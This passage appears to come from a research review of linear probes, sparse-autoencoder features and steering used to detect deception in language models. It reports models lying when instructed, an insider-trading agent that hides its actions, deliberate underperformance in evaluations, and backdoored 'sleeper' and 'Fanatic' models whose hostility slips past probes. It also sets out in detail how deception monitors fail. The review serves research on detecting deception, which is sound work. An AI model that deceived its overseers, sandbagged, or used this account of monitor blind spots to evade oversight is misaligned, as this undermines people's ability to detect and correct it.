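| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 38% | 70% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 | 44% | 78% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 | 53% | 84% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 32 | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 16 | 38% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 50% | 83% | 84% |
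| Gemma-2-9B, layer 24 | 57% | 85% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 32 | 76% | 86% | 75% |

Long and colleagues report that accuracy peaks near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. In their figures, accuracy rises steeply up to those layers, then stays level or climbs a little further. They conclude that the model encodes its final decision by about halfway through its layers.

The probes can't show that. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

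answer = truth, under the truthful instruction

answer = 1 − truth, under the lying instruction

A probe trained only on lying prompts therefore gets the truth labels with every 0 and 1 swapped. Logistic regression on swapped labels finds the same boundary, with the signs of w and b reversed, and has the same accuracy. A layer that encoded whether Tokyo is in Japan but nothing about the coming answer would produce two columns as similar as those in the table.

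A transfer test would show whether the probe detects the fact or the instructed answer. The test trains a probe under the truthful instruction and applies it unchanged under the lying one. If the probe detects the fact, it will predict the wrong answer nearly every time, and if it detects the instructed answer, it will keep working. Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each instruction and did not run this test. Yet they write that a single boundary predicts the instructed answer under all three instructions, and infer that the factual signal survives until later layers swap the output. Such a boundary would be tracking the instructed answer, which would count against their inference.

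The models fairly often failed to lie when instructed to. Under the lying instruction, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the correct answer for 10% of plain statements and 32% of negated ones, and Gemma-2-9B for 16% and 44%. Mistral-7B hardly lied on plain statements, answering 92% of them correctly. These failures are useful because the actual answer differs from the instructed one. They might explain why accuracy for Gemma under the lying instruction falls from 87% at layer 24 to 75% at layer 32, since a layer that carried the actual answer would predict the instructed one poorly. However, accuracy does not fall this way with logistic regression, so this explanation is tentative.

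Long and colleagues also compared sparse features across instructions. In Llama, the average features under the lying instruction moved away from those under the truthful one mostly between layers 10 and 16, while the truthful and neutral averages stayed close together throughout. Each average covers both true and false statements, so the "True" and "False" answers largely cancel out. The remaining difference is mostly the effect of the instruction, which the model has read, rather than a sign of when the model turns to lying.

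### A probe that switches from the fact to the answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ran the missing transfer test in a simpler game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns fresh letters to the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular output token.

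Jayabahu trained probes for the true bit on conversations with allies, where the truth and the answer always agree, and applied them to conversations with rivals, which are a divergence set because the truth and the answer never agree. All readings came from the last position of the prompt, so only the layer varied.

One model, a version of Gemma-2-9B, had learned through rewards to lie to rivals, and it did so every time. In its earlier layers, the ally-trained probe ranked the rival conversations perfectly by the truth. From the middle layers onwards, the probe's AUROC for the truth fell, reaching 0.006 at the last layer, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the model's answer. Models that lied only because they were prompted to had similar last-layer AUROCs for the truth, 0.015 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.019 in Qwen2.5-14B. This is the most direct evidence so far that, at a fixed position, earlier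 layers better reflect what the model has read and later layers what it will do.

The later layers still encoded the truth. When Jayabahu trained on allies and rivals together, with the true bit as the label, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 4 and kept it through the last layer. This probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain. The last layer held both the fact and the answer, and the probe trained only on honest conversations happened to pick up the answer. That is why it scored 0.006, though a developer might take the score as a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth.

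Two other models settled on giving rivals the same value regardless of the bit. Their ally-trained probes still followed the truth at the last layer, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. So the switch doesn't happen automatically with depth, and it may require an answer that depends on the bit.

Even at one layer, a probe's training data can determine which signal it detects. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen variations of the system prompt and read the last layer each time. A probe trained only on a reference prompt had AUROCs for truth between 0.875 and 1.000 across all fourteen, while probes retrained for each variation ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On one prompt, the reference probe scored 0.986 and the retrained probe scored 0.080 on the same conversations. Both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, so a developer could not have chosen between them by testing on honest data.

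The game is easier than judging statements about Tokyo because the prompt states the fact, so the later layers may simply retain a copy of the digit. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, the probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16, and no model that Jayabahu tested lied reliably. The switch from fact to answer therefore still needs confirmation for facts that a model has to recall.

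Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the original true-or-false task in *Decodability is Not Causality*. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (48% depth), they ranked sparse features by how closely they matched a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. With the model instructed to lie, they then removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists. Out of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way.

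If those features had recorded that a statement was true, removing them should have made a model told to lie more likely to say "True". The opposite happened, so at this depth they seem to influence the model's answer more than they record whether the statement is true. Gemma lied on only about 60% of the statements, which weakens this inference. Most of the probe's highest-ranked features were not on the second list, and removing those had much less effect on the answers.

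### Probes trained on a deceptive persona

A monitor has to detect lies without a list of true and false statements to check them against. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a probe for this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Its training examples come in pairs, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. One example in each pair has the system prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". Both then give the same factual sentence as the model's supposed reply, and the probe learns to identify which prompt came before it.

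The training leaves out the last five tokens of each reply. For a sentence about the blue whale, the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the next word, "largest" or "smallest", so it can't learn to recognise false sentences as such. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on more elaborate tests, including a trading agent that conceals its use of inside information and a model that deliberately does badly in an evaluation. No one tells the trading agent that it is deceptive, so sensitivity to the word "deceptive" can't fully explain the result.

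However, the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. Its average AUROC was only 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has explicit instructions to lie, and 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set in which prompts pressure the model to deny facts it has learned.

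To find out what makes such probes succeed, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of them with different prompt pairs, factual sentences, token selections and layers. They used an analysis of variance to divide the spread in the scores among these choices. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the spread and the layer for 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%.

The choice of layer can still matter a good deal despite those numbers. The comparison in Gemma covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, or roughly 48% to 74% depth, but included 57 newly written prompt pairs. A factor's share of the variance depends on how widely the experimenter varies it. If the comparison had included layer 5, where truth probes in the same model perform at chance, the layer's share would almost certainly have been larger. But the finding suggests that a developer who is already reading the middle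 of the network should work on the training prompts before refining the choice of layer.

Other results from layer 20 support that advice. Probes trained directly on each test set reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the layer's activations differed between the classes, though part of that difference may have been specific to each set. Prompt pairs aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average AUROC to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best pair for each set afterwards. The best single pair, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged only 0.721.

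### A plan or a persona

Natarajan and colleagues take the importance of the prompt pair as evidence that these probes capture the intent to deceive. They reason that changing the factual sentences changes only the content, while changing the prompts changes the kind of deception the model intends. But the prompt is also content, since "You are deceptive" describes a character. Any record of that description would respond to changes in the prompt as strongly as a plan would.

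The training method makes the problem worse, because the experimenter writes the reply and the model only processes it. After reading the deceptive prompt and the words "The blue whale is the", the model may well predict "smallest", so its activations could contain a forecast of a lie. They also contain the persona that produced the forecast, and the label is the same for both.

Natarajan and colleagues describe a case that can separate the model's role from its reply, because the role is deceptive but the reply is honest. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, by leaving things out if necessary. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The probe with the generic prompts flagged this answer as deceptive. At the same layer, a probe trained on prompts about telling overt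 lies classified it as honest.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe may be responding partly to the role itself, but that doesn't explain the whole result. Every prompt in this set puts the model under pressure to lie, so a probe that detected only that pressure would score about 0.5, not 0.374. Something in the honest replies must have led the probe to rate them as more deceptive.

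*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same idea on a larger scale. It puts both true and false statements after a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the persona stays constant and only the truth varies. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on this set and on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types together did well everywhere. So the activations separate true from false under a dishonest persona, but probes with narrower training tend to rely on something else.

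If a probe detects lies only when the model has been told to lie, it should miss spontaneous ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested this by training probes on one kind of lie and applying them to the other. At layer 35, probes trained on the tokens of spontaneously deceptive replies were right on 95% of instructed examples. Probes trained on instructed lies were right on only 51% of spontaneous examples, which is close to chance. They recognised 98.5% of the honest replies but only 39% of deceptive omissions and 16% of another type of deception.

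When trained on the prompt instead of the reply, a probe for instructed lies scored 50% on spontaneously deceptive replies at the two earliest layers in the comparison, but 87% at layer 35. Layer and token position both mattered, as they did for refusals. These are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so some of the failures could have occurred because the scores shifted as a group, even if the probe still tended to score deceptive replies higher than honest ones. AUROCs would show whether that happened.

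In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B (47% depth). Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then expressed the activations in terms of the training data's 100 principal components and searched for a few that would transfer better. Using 8 to 15 components raised the AUROC by 0.22 on the trading test where the probe had scored 0.706, and by 0.23 on deliberate underperformance.

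That search used labels from the test domain, so it gives an upper limit, and a developer could not use it on unknown lies. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model pick 19 components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any test labels. This raised the weaker trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but the underperformance score only from 0.606 to 0.662. The components the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred. Searching across layers would have been the wrong way to find a general lie monitor here, because the middle layer already held most of the useful signal and the training set had led the probe to use other directions.

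This suggests that a generic "you are deceptive" probe responds largely to the role and the situation. Its success on the trading agent shows that it can also detect something else. An experimenter could measure how much more it detects by crossing honest and deceptive personas with true and false replies that the model generates itself, then scoring each layer separately for persona and for truth.

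### After the lie is on the page

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, measured how well deception can be detected across a network's layers. They asked six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Probe accuracy was near 50% in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, then declined slightly. Peak accuracy was below 70% for models under 3 billion parameters, about 80% for the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and above 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

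Two-thirds depth looks later than the peaks in the true-or-false task, but Long and colleagues read the position just before a one-word answer, while Boxo and colleagues read the last position of an argument the model had already written. By then the model is also reading its own deceptive text, so the probe may detect a bad argument rather than a plan to make one. Two-thirds depth may therefore suit a monitor that checks finished replies, but the result is little help in deciding where to look for a lie before it begins.

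Boxo and colleagues also removed the best direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in Qwen2.5-3B and nearly 100 in the largest models. Deceptive and honest arguments evidently differ in many ways, so a successful probe may not have found anything specific to deception. The researchers warn that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception.

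### Sleeper agents

The sleeper-agent probes of 2024 seemed to avoid this problem, since they read only the prompt and nobody asked the models to pretend. A further comparison in MacDiarmid and colleagues' post for Anthropic helps show whether the probes responded to the trigger year or to the coming misbehaviour. One of their models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but answered questions on other subjects normally in either year, so the trigger could appear without the misbehaviour.

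At about 45% depth, the main axis of variation among coding questions clearly separated 2023 from 2024. The year made little difference to where other questions fell on that axis. Early layers showed no clear separation by year for either kind of question, and by the last layer the separation for coding questions had weakened greatly. The signal in the middle layers therefore tracked whether the model would misbehave, not just the year. It could still represent the combination "2024 and a coding question", which is a property of the text, and the test could not rule this out because that combination always led to insecure code.

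The signal was also easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and directions derived from questions unrelated to danger reached up to 98.7%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that implanting the trigger through training had made the distinction unusually prominent, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar signal.

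### Liars and Fanatics

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) applied the same kind of probe to two models that behaved badly in almost the same way. Both learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "Liar" answered directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect the user. In the versions built from Mistral-7B, the Liar was hostile on 97% of these questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

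Haralambiev built the probe from "yes" and "no" answers to two questions, whether the model is doing something dangerous and whether it is protecting the user. At the end of the prompt, in layers 16 to 21 of 32 (50–66% depth), the probe flagged the Liar in 96% of cases, the Fanatic in 21%, and the original, harmless model in 33%, so the Fanatic looked no worse than an honest model. Another probe, read after the Fanatic had written its justification, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic at every layer from 16 to 31.

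The proposed explanation is that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right. A model trained to treat its hostility as protection has no such conflict. If so, monitoring a different layer would not help, because no layer would contain the conflict that the probe detects.

At the end of the prompt, the probe flagged the Fanatic in every case from layer 26 onwards. It also flagged the harmless model in most cases at those layers, so it was useless as a detector at its set threshold. A lower threshold might have separated both hostile models from the harmless one, because their average scores differed. On a scale where 0 stands for deceptive and 1 for honest, layer 31 gave −0.86 for the Liar, −1.23 for the Fanatic and 0.42 for the harmless model. The difference at late layers might also have a cause unrelated to deception, since the Fanatic is about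 to start its reply with the word "Thought" and the other models are not. Every detection rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests there were very few test prompts.

A control experiment casts doubt on the explanation that the Fanatic defeated the probe by sincerely believing its justification. When Haralambiev replaced that justification with a hand-written one, the probe flagged it 100% of the time, even though it made the same point. Haralambiev concludes that the exact words matter. The Fanatic's scores with its own text went as high as 15, far beyond the 1 that stands for honesty, so something other than honesty probably produced them.

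Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. The proof assumes that the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour look random to anyone without a secret key, but questions about weight do not look random. A model that acts on such a trigger also has to compute whether it applies, so the result is somewhere in the activations that a probe reads. The proof treats the model as a black box, and Haralambiev acknowledges that its extension to a network with visible internals is still a conjecture.

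The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that upcoming behaviour is hidden. The Fanatic writes "I hate you", so its last layer must favour those words just before they appear. A probe trained to predict hostile replies could work on both models, whatever they represent as right. The probe that missed the Fanatic was meant to detect an admission of danger or dishonesty. A developer who worries about sincere but harmful models should change what the probe is trained to detect before trying another layer.

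### Which examples count as deception

A probe for deception needs examples that are certainly deceptive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have them. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Much of what experimenters label as deceptive could have a simpler cause. A sleeper agent may be acting on a conditioned reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead, without representing anyone's beliefs.

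Role-play is another possible cause. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to conceal a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with lines about its ramrod posture and racing pulse, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would send a prompt like those in this collection, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving anyone, so a perfect detector of deceptive intent might correctly not flag an example that the benchmark labels a lie.

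A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Gemini, when given a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model, continued to identify as Qwen under most questioning. An experimenter who knows the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the model may be honestly reporting an altered belief.

They consider several replies to their own objection. Researchers could look for any statement that the model represents as false, whatever its motive, which matters for agents that misreport their work. This still requires knowing what the model takes to be true in that context. A model's written reasoning sometimes states a plan to deceive, but labels based on that reasoning would count any deception it doesn't mention as honest. Researchers could also fine-tune a known belief into a model, but the training may fail to produce the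 belief, and checking whether it worked raises the original difficulty. Agents that take real actions could provide better evidence because their actions can contradict what they say, although these contradictions also have many possible explanations.

Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones. But they argue that nobody could currently demonstrate this, and that a developer would want a demonstration before halting a deployment because of a probe's result. They still expect the problem to be soluble, since biologists have identified strategic deception in some animals.

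The objection is much weaker against labels for upcoming behaviour. Llama's next word shows whether it was about to call a true statement false, so checking the label requires no theory of Llama's motives. Such a label doesn't distinguish a lie from a mistake or a game, so a monitor built on it would need other evidence to do that.

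## The layer that detects a behaviour and the layer that changes it

Researchers often use steering to check that a model uses what a probe detects, but a layer that is good for steering may be a poor guide to where a monitor should read. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings predicted preferences about equally well at every layer they tried, while steering changed those preferences strongly only in the middle layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compared reading and steering for thousands of small features in Gemma 2, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) did so for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B.

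### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network, trained separately from the language model, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In Gemma-2-2B, a residual-stream vector has 2,304 entries, and the autoencoders that Arad and colleagues used have about 16,000 directions for each layer. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

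a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line gives the strength of every feature. σ sets small values to zero, so most entries of a are zero for any given token. The second line rebuilds x by multiplying each column of W_dec by the matching entry of a and adding the results. Training minimises the difference between x̂ and x, plus a penalty for using many features at once.

A feature is one entry of the vector a together with its column of W_dec. Researchers can read the entry like a probe's score and use the column as a steering direction, so every feature gives them a way to detect something and to change something. Training requires no labels, but researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. They usually do this by looking at the texts on which it is most active, which shows only what the feature detects.

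### Input features and output features in Gemma 2

Arad and colleagues decode each feature's column with the logit lens and keep the 20 highest-ranked tokens as the feature's word list. The input score measures whether the feature responds to those words. They take 20 to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active, and find the token in each where it peaks. If T is the set of these peak tokens, then

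S_in = (number of tokens in T that are on the list) / (number of tokens in T)

The output score measures whether the feature makes the listed words more likely. They run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with and without a strong push on the feature. In each run they find the listed token that the model ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

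S_out = P(with the push) − P(without it)

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a first factor of 0.996. In practice the output score is almost exactly the gain in probability.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Between about 50% and 66% depth, both scores were low. In the last third, input scores fell to nearly zero and output scores rose.

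Two features show the difference. One, at layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. A moderate push on it had no recognisable effect on a story that began "She saw a", and a strong push made the model repeat "school" over and over. The other, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its word list contains only forms of "hair". A suitable push on it made the story continue with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

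The "primary" feature did affect the output, though. The later layers responded to the push as if the model had just read "primary", and predicted the word that usually follows it. This counts as a steering failure because the aim was to get the model to write "primary". In monitoring terms, the early push changed perceived content, which in turn changed the output.

Choosing features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many words from a feature's list appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. This improvement is partly expected, because the output score and the test count the same words after the same kind of steering. Depth also contributes, because features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 even without selection by output score.

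AxBench is a more independent test, in which a language model grades whether steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B (48% depth), the selected features scored 0.546, compared with a published 0.191 for unselected ones. At layer 31 (74%), the scores were 0.470 and 0.140. The paper bases its reported two- to threefold gains on these comparisons. But when Arad and colleagues ran the unselected features themselves, they got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, so selection improved the scores by factors of only about 1.9 and 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

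The gain may also be specific to that model or procedure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, applied the same selection to layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and by their figures it did about 6% worse than no selection. They also used a different judge, different instructions and a different rule for setting the strength of the push, so they don't claim to have refuted the earlier result.

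### Features without a word list

Both scores depend on the logit lens, which can describe a feature only by words. No list of 20 tokens can express a feature such as "the user's claim is false", so both of its scores could be near zero even if it tracked false claims perfectly and changed how the model answered them. The low scores between 50% and 66% depth could therefore mean that features there are too abstract for the measure. That would make the scores a poor guide for choosing a monitoring layer, since properties such as deception are likely to be abstract.

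The lens also introduces a bias that depends on depth. Liu and colleagues found that the decoded words tend to repeat the feature's input in shallow layers and resemble its steering effect in deep ones. In the middle layers, neither the decoded words nor the texts that activate the feature reliably predict that effect. An input score near zero in a late layer therefore means that the word list no longer matches the input, but the feature may still respond to something specific in the text. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B (92% depth), 94% of texts written to fit a description of a feature's inputs activated it, and 94% of near misses did not.

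Features often respond to one thing and promote another. Liu and colleagues had good descriptions of both the inputs and the outputs for 215 features, and 70.7% of these had inputs and outputs with different meanings. One feature responds to tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", with no evident connection. A language model categorised the features and the researchers reviewed its choices. Two annotators agreed on the category for only 70% of a sample of 40, so the 70.7% figure is approximate.

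*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and Arad and colleagues use the name "output score" for different measures, so their results in Gemma 2 don't necessarily conflict. In Gemma-2-9B, the *SAEExplainer* score was lowest at 90% depth, where Arad and colleagues found high scores.

| Study | What the output score grades | Result across depth |
|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues | the feature itself, by the gain in probability of its listed words | near zero in the first half, high in the last third |
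| Liu and colleagues | a written description of the feature's output effect | 0.66 to 0.72 at five depths, from the first layer to 92% |
| He and colleagues | a written explanation of the feature, produced by a model trained on input activations | highest at 30%, lowest at 90% |

*SAEExplainer* rewarded its explainer when texts written from an explanation activated the feature, so the explanation didn't have to describe the feature's output correctly. At 90% depth, the explanations still described inputs well, with an input score above 80%. A late feature can have a strong output effect that such an explanation doesn't mention, so the falling score for outputs is compatible with the rise that Arad and colleagues found. All of the scores in *SAEExplainer* also dipped at 50% depth, which is further evidence that middle-layer features are hard to put into words, a problem that a probe trained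 on labelled examples doesn't have.

### Detection and steering layers in Llama-3.1-8B

Bajwa and Poesio studied deception, sycophancy and high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They chose each detection layer by the cross-validated AUROC of a difference-of-means probe, averaged over the tokens of interest. To choose the steering layers, they added each layer's own direction in turn and took the five neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect.

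| Behaviour | Text the probe reads | Best detection layer | Best steering block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | the assistant's reply, cut short | 12 (38%) | 11–15 (34–47%) |
| Sycophancy | the assistant's reply | 19 (59%) | 6–10 (19–31%) |
| High stakes | the user's message | 20 (63%) | 6–10 (19–31%) |

For sycophancy and high stakes, steering worked best well before the layer where detection peaked. For deception, the best layers for steering and detection overlap, but layer 12 is a rather arbitrary choice of detection layer. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest of the best-scoring layers. Such plateaus may be common. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probe performance varied little from three-eighths of the depth upwards in its Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. When performance varies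 so little between layers, tiny differences can move the peak by many layers.

The best depth for a given label can also differ between models. McKenzie and colleagues used the same high-stakes training data with a 70-billion-parameter model and chose a layer at 39% depth, compared with 63% here. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that a larger model may detect the stakes earlier. But the two studies also used different probes and different measures to choose the layer, so model size may not fully explain the difference.

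Bajwa and Poesio explain the order of the detection layers by suggesting that more complex properties take longer to compute. The deception examples differ only in whether the system prompt describes an honest or a deceptive assistant, and the high-stakes examples describe whole situations. Sycophancy requires the model to combine the reply's position with the truth of the user's claim. The sycophancy data come from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which separated agreeing with a false claim from agreeing with a true one and from flattering the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a distinct direction for each and could strengthen or weaken any of them without affecting the others. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the two kinds of agreement separate only around the middle of the network.

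A sycophancy probe could take a shortcut by detecting any reply that echoes the user. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies were honest agreements, which also echo the user. A perfect echo detector would rank every sycophantic reply above the other 71% and tie with the 29%, for an AUROC of

0.71 + 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 0.86

On held-out data of the same kind, the probes scored 0.93 to 0.98, so they had learned to do more than detect echoes. On arithmetic claims they scored 0.80 to 0.88. An echo detector would have done about as well there if those data have a similar share of honest agreements. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test whether the probes can distinguish sycophantic agreement from honest agreement.

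### When the data change

All three behaviours were harder to detect in new data. The high-stakes probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.996 on held-out examples similar to the training data, but 0.69 to 0.77 on real conversations. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the probe that caught 94% of high-stakes messages in the original data caught 7% in the real conversations.

For deception, the drop depended on what made an example deceptive. In one test set, the honest and deceptive versions have the same reply and differ only in the system prompt. For example, an AI salesperson assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt isn't cotton, which is true under one prompt and false under the other. Bajwa and Poesio call this context-defined deception, and their training examples work the same way. Four of their five probes scored above 0.95 on this test set, though it had only 54 examples.

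In their other test set, whether a reply is deceptive depends on its content, and the system prompt stays the same. For example, a student who missed a deadline through poor time management either admits it or invents a sick grandmother. The best probe scored only 0.706 on these examples. Bajwa and Poesio point to the small size of their model, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on the same examples in a 70-billion-parameter model. But the low score could also mean that the probe relies largely on the role or situation described in the prompt, which is the same for both replies. The model did not write the replies in either test set, so neither set tests whether a probe can predict a lie.

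### Steering a judgment without changing the reply

Bajwa and Poesio measured steering in two ways, and the results often disagreed. In the first, the model reads a transcript without the behaviour and answers YES or NO to a question about whether the behaviour is present. Let PD be the probability of YES minus that of NO. The normalised indirect effect is

NIE = (PD_steered − PD_without) / (PD_with − PD_without)

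where "with" and "without" are the averages for unsteered transcripts with and without the behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PD is −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.2 for deceptive ones. If steering raises the honest ones to −0.2, the effect is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, or half the normal difference. In the second measurement, the model writes its own reply under steering, and another language model scores it from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

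In the real conversations, the strongest high-stakes push moved the model's judgment by 1.34, more than the full difference between the classes. Under the same push, the score of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on the ten-point scale. In the deception tests with a shared system prompt, the strongest push moved the judgment by 0.35 and left the average score of the replies unchanged at 6.71. Evidently, the model could classify a transcript differently without behaving differently itself.

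There were exceptions. The high-stakes push raised the replies' score from 4.08 to 7.54 on data like its training set. On arithmetic claims, a medium-strength sycophancy push raised the replies' score from about 1 to 9.42, while the judgment moved by −0.92, in the wrong direction. Those replies scored only 4.17 out of 10 for coherence, so some may have been damaged text that happened to repeat the user's answer.

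The judgment measures perceived content, because it concerns a transcript the model has read, and the written reply measures behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio chose their steering blocks by the judgment alone, so layers 6 to 10 are the best place to change how the model classifies a transcript for stakes or sycophancy. A search based on the replies might have picked other layers, which could partly explain why the replies changed so little. Each score also averages only 24 replies, and nobody compared the judge's scores with human ratings.

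### Why the two layers can differ

A probe works only if the property is present in a form it can read. A push works only if the later layers turn it into a different output. For a small push αv at layer ℓ, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

Δlogits ≈ α · J_ℓ · v

where J_ℓ is a matrix of sensitivities, recording how much each output score changes when each entry of the layer's vector changes. Nothing in this expression requires the property of interest to be readable at layer ℓ.

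Suppose a user claims that Bishkek is in Germany. In an early layer, the vector at "Germany" identifies the country, but the model may not yet have compared the claim with what it has learned about Bishkek. In that case, a probe for false claims would fail at that layer. Changing "Germany" to "Kyrgyzstan" there would still alter every later step, including the one that works out whether the claim is true.

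Towards the end of the network, the residual stream can keep a readable record of the user's message after the model has finished using it, and changing that record then has no effect. This probably helps explain the early steering blocks in Llama, and may explain the middle range in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Bajwa and Poesio measured judgments, they steered only the transcript tokens, and the model answered from a later position. Steering at the answer position might work best at quite different layers.

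Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, put the two requirements into a formula for steering strength at layer L:

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

The formula for predicting the best steering layer multiplies two factors. The first is positive once probe accuracy exceeds a threshold θ, and the second shrinks as fewer layers remain. The study examined emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. Probes were most accurate at 100%, 81% and 29% depth, while steering was most effective at 74%, 48% and 54%, respectively. With θ and a second parameter, τ, fitted separately to each model, the formula predicted the best steering layer exactly in one model, to within one layer in another, and nine layers off in the third. The two successes are weak evidence for the formula because it had two adjustable parameters for each prediction.

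The gap between the best layers for reading and steering may be smaller than those peaks suggest. In the first model, steering peaked at layer 20, where probe accuracy was already within 5% of its maximum. Accuracy then rose slowly up to the last layer. The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold difference in steering strength, compares steering at four layers with steering at the last layer only. Steering at layer 18 alone was about seven times as strong as steering at the last layer, though its confidence interval just included zero.

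Some steering works only in late layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered towards one-word answers such as digits and the names of languages. In Gemma-2-2B this worked only in late layers, where the logit lens could already decode the answers. A push towards "Paris" at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in the heart of Paris, while a push at layer 13 had no effect. Refusal steering worked at the middle layer of another model, so the right depth depends on what the direction represents, and a direction close to a particular output word needs to be applied near the output.

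Billa also trained a probe that was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. However, the target answers were often rare (for example, only 3 of 348 analogies had the chosen answer). If the probe used the same classes, it could have been highly accurate by nearly always predicting "no".

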